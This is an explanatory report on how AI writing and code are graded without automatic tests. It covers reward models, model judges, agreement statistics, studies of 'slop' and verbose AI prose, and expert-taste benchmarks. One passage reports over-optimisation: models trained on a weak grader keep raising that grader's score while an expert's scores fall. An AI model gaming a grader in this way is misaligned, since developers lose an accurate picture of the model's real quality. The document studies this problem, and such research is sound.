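# Judging the quality of AI writing and code when no automatic test exists: taste, verbosity and slop

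## What it means to grade work that no test can check

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays, explanations, emails and computer programs. A computer can check some of this work automatically. It can run a program against unit tests, which feed the program an input and compare the output with the right one, or it can compare the result of a calculation with a known answer. Researchers call such tasks verifiable. Most writing is not verifiable, and even for code the tests show only whether the program behaves correctly on the inputs someone thought to try. To judge what tests can't check, developers need a grader, which is a person or a piece of software that scores the output. They use the scores both to decide which model is better and to train the next one, so a consistent error in the grader distorts both the comparison and the training.

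Here are two functions, in the programming language Python, that count the even numbers in a list.

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    return sum(1 for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    # Initialize the counter to zero
    counter = 0
    # Check whether the list is empty
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return counter
    # Loop over every index in the list
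    for index in range(len(numbers)):
        current_number = numbers[index]
        is_even = (current_number % 2 == 0)
        if is_even == True:
            counter = counter + 1
        else:
            counter = counter
    return counter
```

Both versions return 2 for the list 1, 2, 4 and 0 for an empty list, and no test of their output on lists of whole numbers will distinguish them. A programmer who has to change the code will notice the difference at once. The second version has a special case for empty lists that the loop already covers, an "else" branch that does nothing, and comments that repeat the line below them.

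Prose has the same problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice, and gets these 60 words:

> Yes, you can freeze rice for up to a month if you cool it within an hour of cooking, by spreading it on a tray, and pack it flat in sealed bags. You can reheat it only once, from frozen, and it needs to be steaming hot all the way through. Rice that sits warm for hours can grow bacteria whose toxin survives any reheating.

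Another chatbot's answer is 300 words long, but the cook learns nothing more from it. It praises the question, restates it, gives the same instructions under four headings with a sentence on why each one matters for food safety, sums them up and offers further help.

The two answers are equally correct, but they differ in length and verbosity. Length is a count of words, and verbosity is how much of the writing or code could be removed without loss to the reader, which is about 240 words in the longer answer. Length and verbosity often go together but are distinct. A caterer who asks how to freeze forty kilos of rice may need all 300 words of a long answer. Even the 60-word answer is verbose for someone who only wanted a yes. Quality is broader and means how well the output serves the person who asked for it. Cutting the rice answer down to "Yes, for up to a month" would make it worse, because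 it would lose the warning about the toxin. Readers call output slop when it looks finished but gives them little of use.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), an annotation study, classifies verbosity and repetition as directly measurable, unlike coherence or tone. That seems only half right, because a script can count words, but judging which ones are unnecessary requires a reader or a good guess about what a reader needs.

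Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, much of it hidden from the user. The length of this reasoning affects cost and speed, but this report is about the answer that the user reads.

### The graders

All other graders imitate people, who are slow and expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgements, Lambert (2025) writes that collecting such judgements well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A typical contract runs for six weeks, and the first weeks are partly spent on calibration. Money may not be enough for expert work. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) point to tasks that only a small group of people can judge well, or whose outputs take too long to evaluate fully.

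A computed metric is a formula that a program applies to the text. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Examples include word counts, line counts and BLEU, the most popular score for machine translation, which measures how similar a text is to a human translation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines another metric, perplexity, as a measure of how well a language model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gives every token a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4. Neither BLEU nor perplexity is a good measure of whether anyone would want to read the text. Wolfe's survey of grading methods, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that metrics like BLEU require a reference answer and mark down good answers that don't resemble it, and that several papers found they correlate poorly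 with human preferences. If the 60-word rice answer were the reference, an equally good answer with different wording would score badly.

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score an answer to a request with a single number, without giving reasons. They train it on a large set of earlier judgements by people or by other models, and collecting those judgements is the expensive part. Each score after that takes little compute, which matters because a single training run can use a hundred thousand scores. Wolfe warns that a reward model can overfit to incidental features of its data, such as formatting or length. The best-known case is length bias, a grader's tendency to score longer answers higher at equal quality.

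A model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade work. It needs no extra training and can explain its verdict, and asking for the explanation before the score tends to make the score more accurate. But its scores vary even when it grades the same work again. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1, a large model from Anthropic, grade short stories out of 100, repeated grades of the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points. The difference between two such grades has a standard deviation of about six, so a five-point gap between two stories graded once each is weak evidence that one is better.

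### The question put to the grader

Whoever or whatever does the grading, the form of the question affects what comes back.

| Form | Question | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? | A number for each answer | One reading per answer, and graders must share a sense of what a 4 is |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two answers is better? | A winner, sometimes with a margin or a tie | Two readings per verdict |
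| Rubric | Which of these criteria does the answer meet? | A result per criterion and a weighted total | Someone must first write the criteria, often afresh for each request |

Absolute scores are the simplest to collect, but a grader may give mostly 3s, which carry little information. Developers commonly use comparisons for training instead. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Developers often discard the margin afterwards and keep only the winner. Winning shows only that an answer was better than the one beside it, and they may both be wrong.

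A rubric makes the reasons for a grade explicit. A rubric for the rice question might give 2 points for answering in the first sentence, 4 for the advice to cool the rice quickly, 2 for a storage time and 2 for avoiding repetition. The short answer gets 10 out of 10. The long one, which opens with praise and closes with a summary, gets 6. Without the two style criteria, both answers would get full marks, so a rubric can penalise padding only if its writer thought to include it.

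### From comparisons to scores

Ten answers to one request make 45 possible pairs, and nobody wants to read 45 verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into one score per answer. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the short rice answer has a score of 1.5 and the long one 0.5, the difference is 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73, so the short answer should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. With equal scores, each answer should win about 50. The formula can also be used to find the difference in scores from the results. If the short answer won 80 of 100 comparisons, its score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a score of 1.5 is meaningless without another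 score to compare it with.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each answer has a fixed value, that a grader perceives this value with some random error, and that the grader picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

To fit a reward model, developers show it many pairs of answers with a known winner and adjust it to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. In the rice example, the penalty is 0.31 if the short answer won and 1.31 if it lost, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that the fitted scores need not match true quality, as long as they put answers in the right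 order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but in training the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

The model of a fixed value plus noise is a convenient simplification. If half of readers firmly want short answers and the other half long ones, the comparisons split evenly and both kinds get the same score, as if no reader had a preference. Lambert makes the more general point that any such model reduces many dimensions of preference to one number.

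### How a score becomes a training reward

The model in training is called the policy, and it starts out able to follow instructions. It writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. On verifiable tasks the score can be the test result. Elsewhere it comes from a reward model or a model judge, and developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. For a fixed grader, Zeng and colleagues give the ideal end point of this trade-off between score and penalty: the new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. Under this formula, a modest preference in the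 grader can become a strong one in the policy. Suppose the policy used to write the long rice answer half the time, and the grader scores it one point above the short one. With β at 0.5, the policy ends up writing the long answer 88% of the time.

Whether training on a grader's scores improves a model's work depends on how accurate the grader is. Ye and Benton trained two models on their own grades, one to write short stories and the other to plan research, and checked progress with a stronger model that stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, but within a few hundred steps they began to fall while the weak grader's scores kept rising, a stage researchers call over-optimisation. Even at their peak, the expert's scores had improved by only 8% as much as they did with direct training on those scores for the stories, and 39% as much for the research plans. The experiment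 covers two tasks, and its expert was itself a language model, but it shows the basic trouble with training on an imperfect grader, whose scores become less reliable the harder a model is trained to raise them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, the usual way to check graders is to compare them with each other. The obvious measure is the share of items on which they agree, but it can make them look much more reliable than they are. Two people who each randomly mark 90% of answers as fine will agree on about 82% of them.

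Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers each mark 100 answers as padded or not padded, first in a collection where padding is common and then in one where it is rare.

| | Padding common | Padding rare |
|---|---|---|
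| Both readers say padded | 40 | 0 |
| Only the first says padded | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says padded | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says padded | 40 | 80 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the first collection, each reader calls half of the answers padded. By chance, they would both say "padded" on a quarter of the answers and both say "not padded" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. AC1 is also 0.60. In the second collection, the readers agree just as often, but kappa is below zero because they rarely use one of the labels and would agree even more often by chance.

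This can produce odd results. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of raters diagnosed personality disorders. One pair agreed that nine of ten patients did not have a certain disorder and disagreed about the tenth, which gave a kappa of 0. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not, because observed and chance agreement are then equal.

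The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for such cases. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, based on the assumption that raters are sure about most items and guess at random only on the hard ones. A lopsided split between labels suggests little guessing, so the chance term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that get the label. This term shrinks as the label gets rarer. For the pair with ten patients, AC1 is 0.89.

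Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 errs in the other direction. The second collection in the table is a version of their example. Its readers never label the same answer as padded, so their agreement is as low as it could be given how often each uses the label, yet their AC1 is 0.76. Kappa is more useful for anyone who wants to find the padded answers. Vach and Gerke also warn against reading AC1 on the usual verbal scale for kappa, where 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", because AC1 is usually higher than kappa.

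The rarity of a label may not explain low agreement between annotators. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, three annotators labelled articles as slop or not, and the kappas between pairs of them were −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. The paper attributes these low values to the low prevalence of slop, but the annotators applied the label to 36% of articles on average. Two people who both used it at that rate would agree by chance 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from an even split. The annotators probably disagreed about which articles were slop.

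*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement score. On small samples, the interval can be so wide that the score is barely informative. One pair in the personality study had a kappa of 0.60 from 19 patients, with a standard error of 0.25, which is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to perfect agreement.

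## What readers call slop, and how it is annotated and counted

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, also meant food waste in the 1800s, and later came to mean anything of little value, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year for 2025 Is 'Slop'* (2025). Merriam-Webster chose it as word of the year for 2025. Fortune (2025) gives the dictionary's newest sense as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity with AI. The Oxford definition, which *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* adopts, adds that people often see such material as inaccurate or unwanted.

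Both dictionaries define slop by its quality. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) also considers how it is made. It describes typical slop as AI output that looks skilled but lacks substance, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and suits mass production.

Low effort and low quality don't always go together. *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (2026), a blog post about scientific writing, describes papers with 60-page appendices and too many intricate figures. These papers may be admirably rigorous, but they are hard to read, and they exist because adding material with AI takes only a few seconds.

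Other people use "slop" for anything that sounds like AI. The forum post *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* is a complaint about meeting recognisable AI prose every day, in blog posts, videos and elsewhere. The extreme version of this view is that the only thing wrong with AI prose is that readers have seen too much of it.

A grader who sees only the text can judge its quality but has to guess how much effort went into it. Someone might get the 60-word rice answer by typing five words into a chatbot, and a columnist with a page to fill might write the 300-word one by hand. The essay *notes on slop* argues that newspapers and television channels also produce form without content, because they have space to fill.

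### A defence of slop

Kommers and colleagues argue that there is so much slop, despite its low value, because people want more content than humans can supply. Many things that one person would enjoy have too small an audience to justify the cost of making them. Their example is a child who would love a video of their own father dancing in his underwear, which AI makes almost free to produce. AI also helps employees churn out reports they don't believe in and dictators produce propaganda, so slop can have a "social function" in this sense without being good.

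Their case for aesthetic value rests on precedent. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch. The songs are now the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has his own museum.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the child's video is hardly slop by Kommers and colleagues' own definition, since it has an audience of one and expresses what that child finds funny. They add that the argument from kitsch would defend spam just as well, and that demand is a poor measure of value because platforms cultivate the appetite for endless content. The spam objection seems the strongest reply to arguments of this kind, because critics' mistaken verdicts in the past show only that this one could be wrong.

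An output's value depends on who receives it, which is the part of the dispute that is useful for grading. The video has value for one child but not for strangers. Similarly, a generated report may suit the person who asked for it and waste the time of fifty colleagues who have to read it.

### What copy-editors marked

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* collects definitions of "slop" from 19 people in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy. Eleven of them had encountered the term before. The researchers sorted the definitions into codes, tried the codes out with five professional copy-editors, and settled on seven.

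| Code | Problem in the text | Experts who raised it | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the topic or request | 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Density | Many words with little substance | 5 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Factuality | Errors and invented claims | 7 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | Slanted wording, or no viewpoint where the text needs one | 2 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition; text that follows a template | 7; 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
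| Coherence | Badly built sentences or a muddled order | 6 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Tone | Wordy, unnatural or needlessly complex language; wrong tone | 5; 4; 1; 3 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Padding falls partly under density and partly under tone. Only two experts mentioned templates, the complaint closest to "I have seen this too often".

Three of the copy-editors then did the full annotation. They read news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search queries averaging 55 words. Human journalists wrote some of the articles, and Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote the others, sometimes with a prompt to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, wrote the answers. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted and coded the problems. All three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their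 work.

The editors hardly agreed on the yes/no verdict. Their kappas were near zero, and even AC1 was only 0.07 to 0.21. They agreed more on where the problems were. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's. But this figure isn't corrected for chance. If one editor highlights half of an article, another's random highlights will overlap with that half at least half of the time.

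Editors could still plausibly see the same faults but weigh them differently. Two editors might mark the same three paragraphs as bad, but only one might think that is enough to make the article slop.

Agreement on the codes is also doubtful. The paper treats factuality, bias, density and coherence as dependable because their AC1 is above 0.5. But their kappas are between 0.11 and 0.18, and AC1 can be high even when two annotators never apply a label to the same text.

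Texts with more highlights were more likely to get the slop label, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for answers. The codes that predicted the label depended on the kind of text:

- In news, they were relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias.
- In answers to search queries, they were factuality and structure.

This makes sense because a 55-word answer has little room for padding and its reader mainly needs it to be right. But some of the correlation may arise because the editors gave their verdict first, and someone who has just called an article slop may look harder for things to highlight.

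### Programs and models as slop detectors

The researchers also tried to predict the editors' verdicts automatically from word statistics, existing text metrics and features of syntax, such as how deeply clauses nest and how many noun phrases a text has. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a random slop text a higher score than a random non-slop text. Guessing gives 0.5. Syntax alone did best, with 0.64 by one statistical method and 0.68 by another, so even the better program would put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

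Language models did no better, although they had the same guide as the editors. The editors labelled 34% of the texts slop, while GPT-5 labelled 8%, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%. The models found between 8% and 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled slop. When a model used the label, the editors agreed 25% to 42% of the time, compared with about 34% for random labelling. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the editors' verdicts were so inconsistent that no grader could have matched all three.

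GPT-5 was also poor at finding the passages. The editors had highlighted only 14% of the characters it highlighted, and it found only 11% of the characters they highlighted. Giving it up to five examples raised these figures to 16% and 13% at best. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached 32% and 30% after fine-tuning, so it seems that models can learn some of the editors' taste.

GPT-5 and the editors agreed on which articles had problems about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it found at least one problem in 80% of articles, compared with 82% for the editors. Editors had highlighted passages in 81% of the articles GPT-5 flagged, and GPT-5 flagged 83% of the articles with editors' highlights. The researchers interpret this as broad agreement, but flagging 80% of articles at random would have given 82% and 80% for those last two figures.

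*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) asked two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, to compare answers containing the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" with versions that kept only Y. Both judges preferred the original on average, even when nothing in the context had suggested X. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude gave the original 0.63 and GPT gave it 0.52. The preference was just as large when the contrast was needed.

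Claude can apparently distinguish needed contrasts from unneeded ones when asked. It labeled the contrasts by working through a list of questions, and the researchers audited its labels. It ignored the distinction only when asked which answer was better.

### Sentences that are hard to read

A text can also be hard to read because it is too compressed. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

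| Construction | Example from a model | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The reader has to work out the structure without a signpost |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret the word |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject and verb don't seem to fit |
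| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Distant related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to keep the first word in mind |
| Rare word pairs | "verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier in September 2026. For comparison they used film subtitles, posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 2,934 school essays with high marks. All nine leading models paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things more often than people did. They also used rare word combinations more often, although the researchers could compare these with human writing only in the essays. In conversation, most of the nine had longer gaps between grammatically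 linked words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". Film dialogue is only a rough match for a chat with an assistant, so the essays are the fairest comparison.

The researchers also had a program translate every sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly keeps the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so a construction that disappears was probably avoidable. Most of the constructions became rarer, especially in chats and coding sessions. The output of the older Llama models changed much less, so the effect isn't the same for all text, though translation would also make a good human writer's prose less distinctive.

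Clark and colleagues infer the difficulty from earlier work, not from a reading experiment of their own. That work also found that some of these constructions are easier to read in familiar combinations, so "the job you hate" probably slows nobody down. The counts are good evidence that the prose is unusual, but weaker evidence of how much effort it takes to read.

They suggest that a possible cause is training on tasks such as mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers and puts little weight on whether a person can follow them. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, for example by dropping an optional "that". Without an added penalty for drifting from the original model, it chose the short form over 98% of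 the time in both of the "that" constructions it had trained on, whereas people vary their choice with the context.

The habit spread to similar constructions that the model had not practised, but to only one of four unrelated ones. This shows that a length penalty can change a small model's grammar, but it doesn't show that such a penalty explains the style of large models. It is also a reason not to treat a lower word count as better writing. Developers may be able to reverse the trend, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

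### "Not X but Y"

The best-known habit of AI prose is to deny one thing to assert a grander one. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for a figure of speech in which speakers go back on their words to strengthen, soften or retract them. Boggia had three sizes of Claude write short English texts in several genres and used a program to count the figure.

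| Genre | Uses per 10,000 words, human | Uses per 10,000 words, Claude | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people and models used the figure equally often. With seven comparisons, there is about a 30% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck, and neither of the two low values here would remain significant after correcting for this. The human speeches are also old, and the speakers include Lincoln and Jefferson.

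The counting program may also overcount the figure in human text. In a check on Italian texts, 82% of the passages an Italian version flagged in model text were real examples, but only 17% of those it flagged in human text were, because it also counted ordinary uses of "but". If the English version makes the same error, the human rates in the table are too high, and Claude overuses the figure more than the table suggests.

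Peng and colleagues have stronger evidence from Mandarin. Across 5,285 answers, five commercial models used the "not X but Y" construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers did. They also checked whether each use was needed. For example, saying that a computer's bottleneck is not the processor but the disk helps a user who has upgraded the processor without success. If nobody has mentioned the processor, "not the processor" is padding. Of 307 uses by models, 53% were correct but unneeded, and about 1% were wrong or misleading. Of the 33 human uses, 33% were unneeded, but with so few uses, the difference could be due to chance.

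Boggia tested several remedies in Italian, where human writers used the figure about 12 times per 10,000 words in arguments and 14 in speeches.

| Remedy | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Training on 570 pairs of better and worse answers | 60.3 | 68.9 |
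| Training on 797 plainly worded answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Writing six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest uses | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Asking for a rewrite without the figure | 59.9 | 0.0 |

Telling the models to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern brought its rate in speeches and arguments close to the human rate, but the drop in promotional texts could be due to chance. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair, taught the model to rank the training pairs correctly, but it kept using the pattern. Training it to imitate plain answers reduced the pattern almost too much.

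That second kind of training used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator can turn up or down. At three-quarters strength, arguments had 12.3 uses, almost exactly the human rate. At one-quarter strength, promotional texts got worse, from 68.5 uses to 96.0.

Boggia aims for the human rate because some corrections are useful, but counts can't show which corrections a remedy removed. Nobody measured whether the treated texts kept their meaning or whether readers preferred them. A model may also swap one form for another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol write research papers from real titles and abstracts and then revise them. In papers based on recent abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

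### Does AI prose annoy only because it is common?

Familiarity does not seem to fully explain why readers dislike a phrase, because readers who are tired of it still accept some uses. Zamaraeva and colleagues have the most direct evidence. In papers on language technology, "rather than" went from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which paper each came from. The first annotator found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying. For the second, the figures were 0% and 8.3%.

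Both annotators were equally weary when judging old and new papers, so weariness alone can't explain the difference. In the annoying uses of "rather than", the writer tended to praise one option and criticize the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". In others, the writer denied a claim they had not made. In a separate set that included papers by GPT models, these denials annoyed the first annotator 52% of the time, compared with 9% for other uses. The second annotator's figures were 21% and 5%. Another "rather than" nearby made no consistent difference, and how often a paper used the phrase overall affected only the second annotator's judgments.

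This is a small test. Both annotators expected the newer uses to annoy them more, and the surrounding sentences may have revealed the year, since a 2026 paper is likely to mention systems that didn't exist in 2019. They also disagreed about which uses were annoying. The first marked 91 and the second 66, but both marked only 19 of the same uses.

The copy-editors' complaints also support this. Irrelevant content and factual errors would bother someone who had never seen a chatbot, and an unneeded contrast makes the reader read a few extra words even the first time.

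The more often a paper uses the phrase, the more likely it is to annoy a reader at least once. If each use has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, and the uses are independent, a paper with eight uses has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of doing so. Allowing for how unevenly papers use the phrase, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first annotator, and 42% contain one that would annoy the second. For 2019, the figures are about 1% or less.

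Some evidence also suggests that repetition really does affect how readers judge a phrase. In two datasets where people chose between chatbot answers, answers containing "rather than" had 24% and 37% higher odds of being chosen, after correcting for length. People who see the phrase in a single answer may like it, and tire of it only after hundreds. But the answers may have differed in other ways, and a contrast that sounds careful in a chat can sound like salesmanship in a research paper. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same passages to people who have read very little AI prose and to people who read it every day.

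## How expert taste is turned into scores, and how far experts agree

Three professional copy-editors disagreed about which articles were slop. Developers still rely on experts to judge work that tests can't check, because experts are supposed to have better taste, the ability to pick the better option before anyone can prove it is better. Researchers measure taste either by counting how often someone's choices match those of experts, or by acting on the choices and seeing how well they turn out.

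Checking how closely a judge's verdicts match those of experts works for almost any kind of output, but it can never show that the judge is better than the experts. Comparing the verdicts with measured results can show this, but only where such results exist, as when an experiment succeeds or fails. An essay has no equivalent result, so most measurements of literary taste measure agreement.

### Professional writers and ordinary readers

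In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues turned a psychological test of creativity into 14 yes/no questions about aspects of a short story such as pacing, the ending and character development. Ten creative writers used them to judge 48 stories. The professionally written stories passed about 85% of these tests, while stories by 2023 models passed between 9% and 30%. The human stories came from the New Yorker, which rejects nearly everything it receives, so the study compared some of the best human work with ordinary model output. The writers agreed moderately on individual questions and more strongly on a story's total score.

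Expert edits can show how to fix a story, which a failed test doesn't. For *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The flaws fell into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tenses. Unnecessary exposition and purple prose are forms of padding, but a paragraph that lacks detail may need more words. No model wrote clearly better than the others. In later comparisons, experts mostly preferred versions edited by other experts.

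Lay readers may not share experts' taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were prompted to do the same. Experts and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. Experts strongly preferred the human versions, but lay readers did not. The experts' odds ratios for choosing the AI text were 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 on quality, where 1 would mean no preference.

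After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts switched to preferring the AI text. The odds ratios rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, and lay readers' preferences also shifted towards the AI text. So the experts had disliked the models' default style, which further training can replace. But 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can sustain a plot, and imitating a known author is easier to judge than writing something new.

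A developer who trains a model on lay readers' preferences could teach it to write prose that professionals dislike, even if both groups report their preferences accurately.

### Researchers judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good proposal for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 ("typical LLM idea") to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

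Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher choosing between two proposals for the same question preferred the same one as someone in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and the 68% for strong confidence comes from only 58 comparisons. Even if those comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about six points, so the rise from 59% could be due to chance. Agreement reached 83% when the researchers also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, but only 18 comparisons met both conditions.

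For its final test, *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would match these answers 77% of the time. Often no other person had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one score for each, drawn from people outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, according to the forum post on *TASTE*.

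The 77% figure ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs are dropped when a proposal appears too often. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly understates agreement because people use the five-point scale differently, but they tested their filters on the same judgements, which could make the figure too high. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so a model that fails the test may mainly be failing to match those two people's taste.

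The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers, and the worst matched 41%. If 19 people tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the best would typically match about 60% too. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which is some evidence of skill, but four of the other models tested did not improve consistently.

A score below chance can show that a model is consistently applying a different criterion from the human graders. Both the graders and the models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often based their choice on this anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Opus 5 matched the researchers 22% of the time with the question visible and 39% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading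 models.

Models also seem to detect some of what the researchers value without using it in their own judgments. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Similarly, in the Mandarin study of "not X, but Y", a judge could identify unneeded contrasts but didn't mark them down.

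One reader of the *TASTE* post objected that only the humans got to discuss their verdicts. An author conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked it over. Another reader calculated that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion on months of work.

### Why a perfect judge would not score 100%

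Suppose that one option in every pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Two experts who are each right on 80% of pairs agree on 68% of them if their errors are independent. If one expert's choices serve as the answer key, a judge's measured accuracy will also differ from its true accuracy.

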